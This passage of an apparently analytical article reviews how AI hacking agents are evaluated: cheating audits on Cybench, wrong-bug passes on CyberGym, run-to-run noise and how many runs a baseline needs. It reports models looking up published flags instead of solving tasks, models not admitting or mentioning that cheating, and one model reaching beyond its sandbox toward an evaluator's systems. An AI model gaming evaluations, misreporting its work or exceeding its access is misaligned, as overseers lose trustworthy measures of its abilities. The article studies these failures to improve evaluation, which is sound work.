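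Telling the models not to cheat helped a lot, but eight of them still had unclean passes under the severe prompt. The prompts also worked better against web lookups than against agents searching their own environment. Attempts with a web lookup fell from 161 under the plain prompt to 25 under the severe one, while attempts with an environment search rose from 15 to 20.

In a blog post about the study, Kouremetis (2026) adds that the prompts backfired in four models and made them cheat more. The paper treats such increases as ordinary variation between runs. That reading is safer because each model was run only once with each prompt.

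### Scores inflated up to fivefold

The claim that cheating inflated scores by up to five times is based on GPT-5.4's results under the plain prompt, where it passed ten tasks, only two of them without cheating. Its results under the other prompts show that it could solve more than two tasks without cheating.

| Model | Plain prompt: passes (clean) | Standard prompt: passes (clean) | Severe prompt: passes (clean) |
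|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (9) | 13 (12) | 9 (9) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 (2) | 10 (6) | 5 (4) |

A shortcut makes a pass poor evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the ability. When the team told GPT-5.4 not to look for answers, it solved nine tasks cleanly, so by that measure its original ten passes overstated its ability by about 10%. Opus 4.8 is an even clearer case, because with the same instruction its clean solves rose from eight to 20, one more than its total passes under the plain prompt.

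The same holds for the whole group. The 41.5% pass rate is 1.6 times the clean-solve rate under the plain prompt, but only 1.2 times the rate under the severe one. Roughly half of the apparent inflation disappears when the prompt gives the models a reason to do the work themselves.

This is partly because the audit counted a search as cheating even if it found nothing useful. Under the plain prompt, 89 of the 167 attempts with a shortcut failed anyway, and some of the other 78 may have passed without any help from the search.

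Sometimes, though, models probably used the shortcut on tasks they couldn't have solved without it. Five tasks accounted for 40 of the 78 unclean passes, and no model solved any of the five cleanly under the plain prompt. Two of them, diffecient and frog-waf, had 20 of those unclean passes, but models solved them cleanly a total of nine times under the severe prompt. The other three had the remaining 20, and no model solved any of them cleanly under the severe prompt. Many of the models could probably have solved the first two without the shortcut, but probably not the other three.

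A single transcript rarely shows whether a model could have solved a task on its own. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on a web application for more than 200 messages, then looked up a published solution and found the step it was missing. Kouremetis and colleagues write that the model could not solve the task on its own, but the transcript shows only that it had not solved it before looking up the solution.

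Chance also affects these comparisons. When a model attempted the same task under two prompts without taking shortcuts, the outcome differed 18.9% of the time. The team infers that two runs of one model can easily differ by four tasks out of 23. GPT-5.5's small changes from prompt to prompt are therefore not evidence of a real difference, while Opus 4.8's rise from eight clean solves to 20 is far too large to attribute to chance. The rise from 132 to 174 across all models also looks too large, since at the same rate chance would seldom move the total by more than about 20.

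Opus 4.8's clean solves fell from 20 to 14 under the severe prompt, a drop slightly larger than chance would easily explain. The threat of automatic failure may have made the model avoid legitimate steps as well, but a single run isn't enough to establish that.

It is also fair to object to the word "cheating", because the plain prompt did not forbid web searches and the scaffold supplied a search tool, so a model that used it broke no stated rule. That matters a great deal for judging the model's honesty but much less for a baseline, since a score made up of looked-up answers is a bad measure of hacking ability whether or not the model knew it should not look them up.

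### Why earlier counts were so much lower

Two previous audits of Cybench suggested that cheating was rare. Hamin and Edelman reported in November 2025 that the agent had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues report that an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful transcripts, or 3.4%. The Dreadnode team calls the true level "an order of magnitude worse". However, the three headline figures are percentages with different denominators.

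| Count | Cases | Share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | successes due to cheating | all logs | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | successes due to cheating | successful transcripts | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, plain prompt | passes with any sign of a shortcut | passes | 37.1% |
| The same | the same | all attempts | 15.4% |
| The same | attempts with a shortcut, passed or not | all attempts | 33.0% |

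Successful cheating makes up a much smaller share when the denominator is all logs, because most logs may be failures without cheating. CAISI's 0.3% should therefore be compared with 15.4%, and the 3.4% with 37.1%. Both gaps are still very large, so the denominators explain only part of the disagreement.

Definitions explain more of it. CAISI counted a case only if the agent found the flag or a walkthrough and a person confirmed that this was how it succeeded. It counted four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. CAISI notes that unsuccessful attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common. For example, all the models in its check on guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Stein, Brown and colleagues also looked for solutions that the agent had obtained, whereas the Dreadnode audit judged a search by what the agent was looking for.

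The conditions differed too. CAISI's logs came from older models, which had to reach the internet through general-purpose command-line tools. Dreadnode gave newer models a search tool, and its plain prompt did not discourage them from using it. Under its severe prompt, only 5.9% of passes were unclean, close to 3.4%. Cybench has no single cheating rate, because the rate depends on the models, tools and instructions.

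AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also from July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tasks, which do have explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In the Dreadnode study, the same model tried a shortcut in 57% of attempts under the plain prompt, 30% under the standard one and 9% under the severe one. Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. An evaluator therefore can't correct an unaudited score by subtracting a typical amount of cheating.

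### Passing with the wrong bug

An audit can also find passes that are wrong even though the agent took no shortcut. CyberGym compares two versions of a program that may differ by several bug fixes, so an input can pass by triggering one of the other bugs fixed between them.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked how often this happens. They treated the crash report that accompanies each task as the best evidence of the intended defect. They then checked whether the task's other materials match that report (task validity) and whether an agent's input triggers the same defect (outcome validity).

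They judged the materials for 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent. In 205 of these, the repaired version still contained a defect that fit the description. An agent that finds this defect may crash both versions and fail the task despite following the description. In another 110, the description and the patch pointed to a different defect from the crash report, so an agent that followed the description could look in the wrong part of the program. The remaining 23 had a misleading description or an unrelated patch.

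For the second question, Ding and Wu ran GLM-5.3 once on every task, with Claude Code as the scaffold and web tools turned off. It passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. They judged that 1,187 of the passing inputs triggered the intended defect, 89 triggered a different one, and ten left too little evidence to tell. Counting only the 1,187 lowers the score to 78.8%.

Fixing the inconsistent tasks would not have removed all the wrong-bug passes, because 39 of the 89 came from tasks whose materials looked fine. In one such task, the intended bug was in the code that reads one kind of table in font files. The agent's input crashed a different part of the same library, and it passed only because the repaired version included an unrelated fix for that part.

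The agent found a genuine vulnerability, which takes skill and isn't cheating. The 78.8% is a stricter measure, of reproducing a specified defect, and the 85.3% is a looser measure, of finding defects of roughly the right kind. Ding and Wu sensibly ask benchmark designers to state which of these they want to measure. In the setting they tested, the agent sees the description but not the crash report, so it seems harsh to blame the agent when the two disagree.

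Their strict score also corrects only for false passes. A further 20 inputs seemed to trigger the intended defect but crashed both versions, so they still count as failures. Counting them as passes would raise the score to 80.1%. Some may be valid passes, but the study didn't establish why the repaired versions crashed.

The more serious uncertainty comes from the reviewer. A program accepted 782 of the 1,286 passes because the type of crash and the last three relevant function calls matched the crash report. Ten others lacked enough evidence, and the remaining 494 required a judgment about whether two different-looking crashes had the same cause. A language model, deepseek-flash, made nearly all of these judgments, and no human independently checked its verdicts. If a tenth of both its acceptances and its rejections were wrong, about 40 accepted passes would be wrong-bug passes and about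 nine rejected ones would be correct, lowering the score to roughly 76.7%. The automatic matches could also contain errors, since two different bugs can crash in the same place.

The count of 338 inconsistent tasks has better support. The same language model assessed every task twice, and human experts decided the 107 cases where its answers disagreed. Reviewers who did not know the labels then rechecked 90 of the other 1,400 tasks and changed two, both from inconsistent to consistent. The 78.8% has had no comparable check and comes from a single run of one model. It is good evidence that CyberGym accepts some wrong bugs, but it is too uncertain to replace 85.3% as the baseline for GLM-5.3.

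### What an audit needs

An auditor needs transcripts that show the agent's commands and their output, because asking the agent what it did is not enough. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted the shortcut too. AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results, and that as far as it knows none of those results include successful cheating. Such statements are uncommon. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from the four developers in their study that evaluate hacking ability, and none of the reports described an audit of those results.

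The task also needs clear rules, because otherwise the auditor has to decide afterwards what the agent should not have done. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI made one prompt too lenient and another too strict. Its Cybench prompt did not tell agents that they couldn't look up solutions. Its CVE-Bench prompt forbade any additional information about the vulnerability, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code to study it. CAISI now recommends stating all the rules that evaluators will enforce, and no others. After it rewrote its own prompts, its automated reviewer raised fewer false alarms.

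Rules alone did not stop every model in the Dreadnode study, so the evaluator should also put the answers out of reach. The simplest way is to cut off the internet. A fresh random flag is not a substitute, because an agent can still follow a published walkthrough to get it. But agents also use the internet to install software and read documentation, so for hacking tasks CAISI allows package installation and access to a short list of approved websites. The evaluator also has to remove solution files from the environment itself.

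Isolation protects the evaluator as well. A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible to solve, and a model trying to get around it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. The incident is another reason to confirm that a task has a working solution before running an agent on it.

Automated reviewers make it practical to check thousands of transcripts, but people have to check the reviewers. It is tempting to read only the transcripts that the reviewer flagged. That finds false alarms but can't find shortcuts that the reviewer missed, so the sample should include transcripts it considered clean. A useful rule of thumb is that if people check n randomly chosen cases and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below

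$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Ding and Wu found no errors in the 40 tasks they rechecked from the group with consistent materials, so up to about 7.5% of that group could still be wrong. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 would have lowered that limit to 3%. For one model on 23 tasks, reading everything makes more sense than sampling. CAISI found that its automated reviewers did much better when they had the intended solution to compare with.

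Some passes will remain unclear. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) looked for positive evidence of a solution instead of signs of a shortcut. In 72.9% of the cases in which an agent recovered a flag, the transcript showed that something the agent ran had produced it. In another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked the flag out by reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Models' scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6% when only the first group counted, but that count overstates the problem because it treats legitimate reasoning as a failure. According to the paper, even a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on very easy tasks.

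The last decision is how to score an unclean pass. CAISI suggests that evaluators can discard such attempts when they are rare and automatically mark them as failures when they are common. The choice can change the score substantially. Under Dreadnode's plain prompt, Opus 4.8 tried a shortcut on 15 of the 23 tasks and solved the other eight cleanly. It scores 35% if the evaluator counts the 15 as failures, but 100% if the evaluator discards them, because agents tend to try shortcuts on the tasks they find hard, which leaves the easy ones.

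Evaluators should therefore report both the pass rate and the clean-solve rate on the full set of tasks. For Opus 4.8 under the plain prompt, the rates were 83% and 35%. The clean-solve rate alone would also have been misleading. It put GPT-5.5 far ahead of Opus 4.8, with 15 clean solves to eight, but under the standard prompt Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 17.

A wide gap between the two rates is a reason to run the tasks again with clear rules and the shortcuts closed. In this case, Opus 4.8's pass rate and clean-solve rate were both 87% on the second run. That figure is a much better baseline candidate than either of the first two, though it still comes from one attempt at each task.

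## How many runs, and on how many models

Some researchers would accept Opus 4.8's 87% on Cybench as a baseline after one run, but others would want several more before comparing it with anything.

The main argument for accepting single runs is cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. It left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because the expected cost was about $20,000. Running everything twice on the same budget would have meant covering about half as many models or benchmarks. Gaps between systems are also often too large to be luck, and some benchmarks are fairly stable. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reran its 170 video-game tasks and found only limited variation in the overall scores.

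Jarmak (2026) takes the opposing view in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, where a heading reads "One run is one draw". The score from a single run doesn't show how much the next run's score would differ, so a reader can't tell whether a three-point lead is an improvement or luck.

Which side is right about a given comparison depends on how large the gap is relative to the noise, so somebody has to measure the noise.

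### 60,000 attempts at the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, did this for SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Mistral's larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the team's own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, the recommended one and zero. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

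The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run falls from the average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. It is the better figure for planning because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, averaged 31.4% but scored anywhere from 28.8% to 32.4%. A team that used the lowest of those runs for its old version and the highest for its new one could have reported a 3.6-point gain without changing anything.

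Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores less variable. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4% and left the standard deviation at 1.0 point. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

An agent's results vary between runs partly because every step builds on the ones before it. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens. Then one proposed to search for a particular piece of code, and the other proposed to check the source code. The first searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

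The 1.5-point figure comes from three open models on one benchmark, and other benchmarks can be much noisier. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of that noise came from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria for each run, whereas a program that compares a submitted flag with the correct one doesn't add such noise.

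### From noise to a number of runs

Suppose the true averages of two agents differ by δ points, each run has a standard deviation of σ, and each agent runs n times. The measured difference then has a standard error, the standard deviation of an estimate, of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good agents would produce such a difference only 5% of the time. But if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck would push the measured value below the threshold about half the time. To pass the test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

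$$\delta \geq (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

Solving for n gives the number of runs each agent needs:

$$n \geq \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a gap of 2 points requires 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or nine runs per agent. A gap of 1 point requires 36, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. A gap of 5 points requires two runs, and one of 10 points requires one. Bjarnason and colleagues report these counts and acknowledge that the larger ones are a burden for academic groups. Two agents with 36 runs each would make 36,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified.

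The smallest counts are too low for a team with no prior estimate of σ, because the formula assumes that σ is known. If a team runs each agent twice and estimates σ from those four totals, the difference has to exceed 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. The results on individual tasks contain much more information about noise than the totals do.

### The noise on XBOW

Codex on GPT-5 solved 70 of the 104 XBOW tasks in each of its two runs, but it solved 11 tasks only in the first run and another 11 only in the second. The outcome changed on 22 tasks, and the totals alone don't show this noise.

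Those 22 changes are enough to estimate the noise. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the result has a variance of p(1 − p). Two runs disagree on the task with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice as much. Half the number of changed outcomes is therefore an estimate of the variance of a run's total, provided that luck on one task is independent of luck on the others:

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{22/2} \approx 3.3 \text{ tasks, or } 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

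The same calculation works for every agent that Dhakal and colleagues ran twice:

| Plain agent | Model | Solved in each run | Tasks that changed | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 70, 70 | 22 | 3.2 points |
| OpenCode | GPT-5 | 57, 54 | 23 | 3.3 points |
| Pi | GPT-5 | 58, 46 | 26 | 3.5 points |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 84, 82 | 18 | 2.9 points |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 96, 96 | 6 | 1.7 points |

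Codex is much less noisy on GPT-5.5 because it solves most of the tasks every time. Noise is greatest on tasks that an agent solves about half the time, so a suite is usually noisiest when it is neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

We can also use these figures to estimate how much of the architecture residuals could be luck. Suppose MAPTA's published score came from a single run with the same noise as Codex. The difference between that run and the average of two Codex runs has a variance of 11 + 11/2 = 16.5, so the standard error is 4.1 tasks, or 3.9 points. MAPTA's lead of 9.6 points is about 2.5 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about 1.4% of the time. For PentestGPT V2, the variance is 9 + 9/2 = 13.5 and the standard error is 3.5 points. Its lead of 5.2 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about 14% of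 the time. If its 85% was the best of three trials, the evidence for a real lead is even weaker.

This check is rough because another pair of Codex runs could easily have disagreed on 13 tasks or on 31, which would put MAPTA's lead between about two and three standard errors. MAPTA probably scored higher than Codex under the conditions of the two studies, but PentestGPT V2 may not have.

Codex's lead over the other plain agents is much more certain. It averaged 14.5 more tasks than OpenCode (over four standard errors) and 18 more than Pi (over five). The detailed security prompt probably lowered Codex's score, since the drop of nine tasks is three standard errors. The drop of six tasks with the whole-system prompt is 1.8 standard errors, so it may have been chance.

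### More runs or more tasks

The calculations so far treat the 104 tasks as fixed. We can therefore judge whether MAPTA would again solve more of these tasks than Codex, but not whether it is better at attacking web applications in general, because a different set of 104 tasks might have suited Codex better.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* draws the same distinction. According to ExecutiveGov, it separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on a broader population of similar questions. More runs keep making an estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise, but they improve an estimate of generalized accuracy only up to a point.

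Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, worked out where that point is. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of a score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

Here σ_b² measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task, and μ_w is the average noise between runs on one task. Extra runs reduce only the part that contains μ_w, while extra tasks reduce both parts.

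Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed or failed all five times, so there was little noise to average out. Even with unlimited runs, the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) would have narrowed by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. They therefore recommend using two or three runs to measure the noise and spending the rest of the budget on more problems.

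Their models wrote a single answer at a low temperature, and the team warns that agents with tools need separate treatment. The XBOW results suggest that repeating runs helps more with agents. For Codex on GPT-5, noise between runs accounts for almost half of the variance per task (0.106 out of 0.220), so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by about 28%.

New hacking tasks are also expensive compared with new attempts at old ones. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most efficient number of runs when a new task costs c_p and an attempt costs c_g:

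$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}}.$$

If a new web application cost only $100 to build and check, and an attempt cost $0.27, as it did for Codex, the best design would run every task about 19 times. The exact number isn't important, because precision changes slowly around the optimum, but a team whose tasks are expensive to build and cheap to attempt has little reason to stop at one run.

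### Why ten attempts are not ten tasks

Repeated attempts can also make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose agent A solves six tasks that agent B fails, and B solves four that A fails. This is very weak evidence that A is better, with a p-value of 0.75 (equal agents would produce a split at least this uneven 75% of the time). Now suppose both agents run the suite 20 times and get the same results each time. Counting every attempt as a new task gives a split of 120 to 80 and a p-value below 0.01, although the later runs added no information. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses the same argument to show that this mistake can make a p-value arbitrarily small.

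Zhou and colleagues ran each of 99 problems five times, giving 495 results per prompt for each model. Treating these as 495 separate problems would have made the interval for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should be. For performance on the 99 fixed problems, the same interval would have been about twice as wide as it should be, because this method counts differences in difficulty as noise between runs. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard.

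Repetition is still useful on a small suite. *When LLMs get significantly worse* notes that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, ran a 30-question mathematics test ten times and a test of over 12,000 questions only once. That is a sensible use of money, but repeating the smaller test doesn't add new questions to it. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is a more extreme case, with 52 runs of each pairing on a single coding task. This is a good way to study variation, but one task is a poor basis for ranking coding agents in general.

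### Comparing agents task by task

The choice of tasks matters less when two agents attempt the same ones, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference in scores on each task, then averaging those differences.

In an invented example, agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 66. If B solves every task that A solves plus six more, all six disagreements favor B, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03. If B solves 23 tasks that A fails and A solves 17 that B fails, the p-value is about 0.43. An unpaired test uses only the totals, so it gives the same p-value in both cases.

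Dhakal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.023 for the first runs of Codex and Pi, which matches a split of 18 tasks to 6 in Codex's favour. The two agents' results therefore seem to have differed on about 24 tasks, hardly more than the 22 on which Codex's results differed between its own runs. But those 22 changes were evenly split between gains and losses.

A paired test on single runs can still mislead. Pi solved 19 tasks only in its first run and 7 only in its second. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for that split, which is significant by the usual standard even though both runs used the same agent. Dhakal and colleagues ran seven configurations twice, so one such result isn't very surprising, but a p-value of 0.02 or 0.03 from one pair of runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Codex's lead over Pi is convincing mainly because it held up in the second run.

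Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a gap between two models must be to reach significance on the 164 problems of HumanEval. For two typical models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs alone reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs does little to make one model's score a more precise predictor of its performance on new problems, because differences in difficulty between problems dominate. Wang compared pairs of models on the same problems, where much of the difficulty cancels out and noise between runs is usually the larger part of what remains. A baseline is meant for comparison, so Wang's result is more relevant here, at least when both sides have published their results for each task.

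The cancellation is less complete when agents have different strengths. MAPTA did much better than Codex on template injection and worse on cross-site scripting, so a suite with a different mix of these tasks could considerably change the gap between the two agents, no matter how many times each one ran.

### What three runs can show

Hacking evaluations often stop at about three runs. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to deal with this. Its protocol scores an agent on the vulnerabilities it reports instead of on flags, and the code is released as EthiBench. The researchers tested two specialised systems, Strix and PentAGI, with four models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each setup attacked three deliberately vulnerable applications with 108 known vulnerabilities, three times.

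For each comparison, the team recommends reporting the p-value from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both agents' scores vary equally, and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. With Sonnet 4.6, PentAGI beat Strix by 12.35% on the F1 score, which combines the share of reports that were correct with the share of known vulnerabilities that the agent found. The p-value was 0.0577, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cohen's d was 2.168, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

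Conde and colleagues are right that a p-value of 0.0577 from three runs doesn't show that the systems are equally good. But Cohen's d adds less than they suggest. With three runs of each system, the test statistic is d multiplied by 1.22, so both come from the same information. An estimate of d from six runs is also very uncertain.

The convention for a "large" effect also fits agents poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, where a run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gap of 2 points has a d of 1.3. That counts as large, but few people would choose an agent because of it. An interval in the original units would be easier to interpret. For PentAGI's lead over Strix, the interval runs from roughly −1% to +25%. PentAGI is probably better with this model, possibly by a lot, but three runs are too few to give a more precise estimate.

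Evaluators can also combine repeated runs, but the benefit depends on the scoring rule. On a flag-based suite, another attempt can never lower the number of tasks solved at least once. In Conde and colleagues' evaluation, combining the findings of three runs raised the overall F1 score of every setup. The F0.5 score gives more weight to the share of reports that are correct, and PentAGI with Sonnet accumulated so many false reports that its combined F0.5 fell below its single-run average.

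### Why one model is not enough

No number of runs can show whether a result holds for another model. Bjarnason and colleagues' averages at the recommended temperatures make this very clear:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Effect of switching to R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 23.9% | +7.5 points |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% | +3.0 points |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% | −28.6 points |

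Each figure is an average of ten runs, and even the three-point gain is about five standard errors. Devstral-2 loses almost half its score in R2E-Gym, yet a team that tested only Qwen3-32B would have confidently concluded that R2E-Gym was the better scaffold. Model rankings also depend on the scaffold, since Devstral-2 is 32 points ahead of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent but about level with it in R2E-Gym.

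The study doesn't establish why the scaffolds affected the models differently. R2E-Gym's limit of 100 tool calls per attempt, compared with nano-agent's 500, may have hurt Devstral-2 more than the others. DeepSWE-preview was also trained to code in R2E-Gym, although it gained less from that scaffold than Qwen3-32B, which was not trained there.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports a milder case on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. If SeeAct were the baseline and somebody tested a new scaffold only on Claude, the baseline would be easy to beat. The same concern applies to Codex on XBOW, where it has run only on OpenAI's models.

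Few earlier studies could have detected such reversals. The leaderboard's team found that only two of its nine benchmarks had earlier results from the same scaffold on four or more of the models the team tested.

Testing several models is also a kind of repetition. The leaderboard compared a general-purpose scaffold with specialised ones in 12 model configurations on each of two benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. The comparisons are not fully independent, because some models were tested at two reasoning settings.

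This is evidence that specialised scaffolds can help, but it is somewhat at odds with the XBOW results, where a plain agent did nearly as well as the specialised systems. One possible reason is that the leaderboard's team built its own general-purpose scaffold, which may have been weaker than a commercial coding assistant. The leaderboard's models also date from 2025 or earlier, and none of its benchmarks involves hacking.

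How many models a baseline needs depends on the claim. A plain agent on GPT-5.5 is enough to support the claim that a scaffold adds five points to GPT-5.5. If the claim is that the scaffold improves hacking agents in general, the team should run both the scaffold and the plain agent on models from at least three developers. This is still a modest check, because even if the scaffold made no difference on average, all three models would show a gain or all three would show a loss a quarter of the time. But it would catch a reversal like the one with Devstral-2, so two runs on each of three models are usually more informative than six runs on one.

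### How many runs to make

This table applies the formula to the three levels of noise above. It gives the number of runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap on a fixed set of tasks:

| Gap | SWE-bench Verified (1.5 points of noise) | XBOW, Codex on GPT-5 (3.2 points) | LiveMCPBench (5.4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 160 | 458 |
| 2 points | 9 | 40 | 115 |
| 5 points | 2 | 7 | 19 |
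| 10 points | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 20 points | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On XBOW, seven runs of Codex on GPT-5 would cost about $194, and 40 runs about $1,100. It is therefore affordable to test a claimed 5-point gap properly, but a 1-point gap is rarely worth claiming. Codex's scores vary less on GPT-5.5, so two runs per agent would be enough for a 5-point gap if the new system were equally consistent.

A team that doesn't know how much scores on its benchmark suite vary between runs can run everything twice and count the tasks whose results change. If the gap between the two agents is several times the standard error estimated from that count, the team doesn't need more runs. Otherwise, it can use the formula to decide whether it can afford more runs, or report that the agents are too close to separate.

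One run is enough when the gap is very large or the suite is. Wang offers a rule of thumb for comparing single runs of two models on the same N tasks, in which the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/N},$$

where p is the score. It covers both the noise between runs and the choice of tasks. A true gap needs to be about 2.8 times as large for a reliable comparison. That is roughly 22 points on the 40 tasks of Cybench at a score of 50%, 13 points on XBOW at 67%, and 2.6 points on the 1,507 tasks of CyberGym at 85%. Wang did not derive the rule from hacking agents, so these are only estimates, but they show why one run on CyberGym can be worth more than several on Cybench.

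A single successful run can also prove that something is possible. If a plain agent solves a task cleanly once, the task does not require a specialised scaffold, even if the agent fails on the next attempt.

By these standards, Opus 4.8's 20 clean solves on 23 Cybench tasks show that it is a capable hacking agent. Its three-task lead over GPT-5.5, which solved 17 under the same prompt, is only about 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to rank Opus 4.8 higher.

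## When a provisional result may be called a baseline

Opus 4.8's 87% on Cybench comes from one attempt at each task, but anyone testing another agent on those tasks may have no better score to compare it with. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a score a baseline straight away.

The argument for calling an early result a baseline is that a new benchmark is hard to use without a reference score, and nobody can correct a score they haven't seen. Wang and colleagues spent over $40,000 in API credits on the first CyberGym evaluations. To save money, they turned off or minimised extended reasoning in the main comparison wherever a model allowed it. Several runs of every model at full reasoning would have cost far more. The best model in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of the tasks. Some of the early scores were too low, but publishing them gave other teams scores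 to beat and criticise.

The case against calling a provisional result a baseline is that people copy scores without their caveats. MDASH, a Microsoft system that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find software vulnerabilities, scored 96.55% on CyberGym in June 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026), that score counted any crash, even one caused by a different bug from the one in the task. The headline of Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* gives the score without this caveat. A later version of MDASH scored 96%, again counting any crash, and The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* reported a 12-point lead over Anthropic's Mythos without mentioning the caveat.

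Even careful readers can get the test conditions behind a result wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that published CyberGym scores are not directly comparable, but wrongly describes the original paper's results as coming from a subset of 300 tasks. Wang and colleagues used that subset for some experiments and all 1,507 tasks for their main comparison of models.

Some missing caveats matter much more than others, and for the common ones we can estimate how much.

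### Reporting the best run

Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks, the number in Cybench. It averages 50%, and its score has a standard deviation of 7.9 points from run to run. A team that makes five runs and reports only the best will report about 59% on average. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the expected best of k runs is

$$\text{average} + m_k\,\sigma,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of one run and m_k depends only on the number of runs.

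| Runs made | m_k | Points added on the 40 tasks (σ = 7.9) | Points added with σ = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

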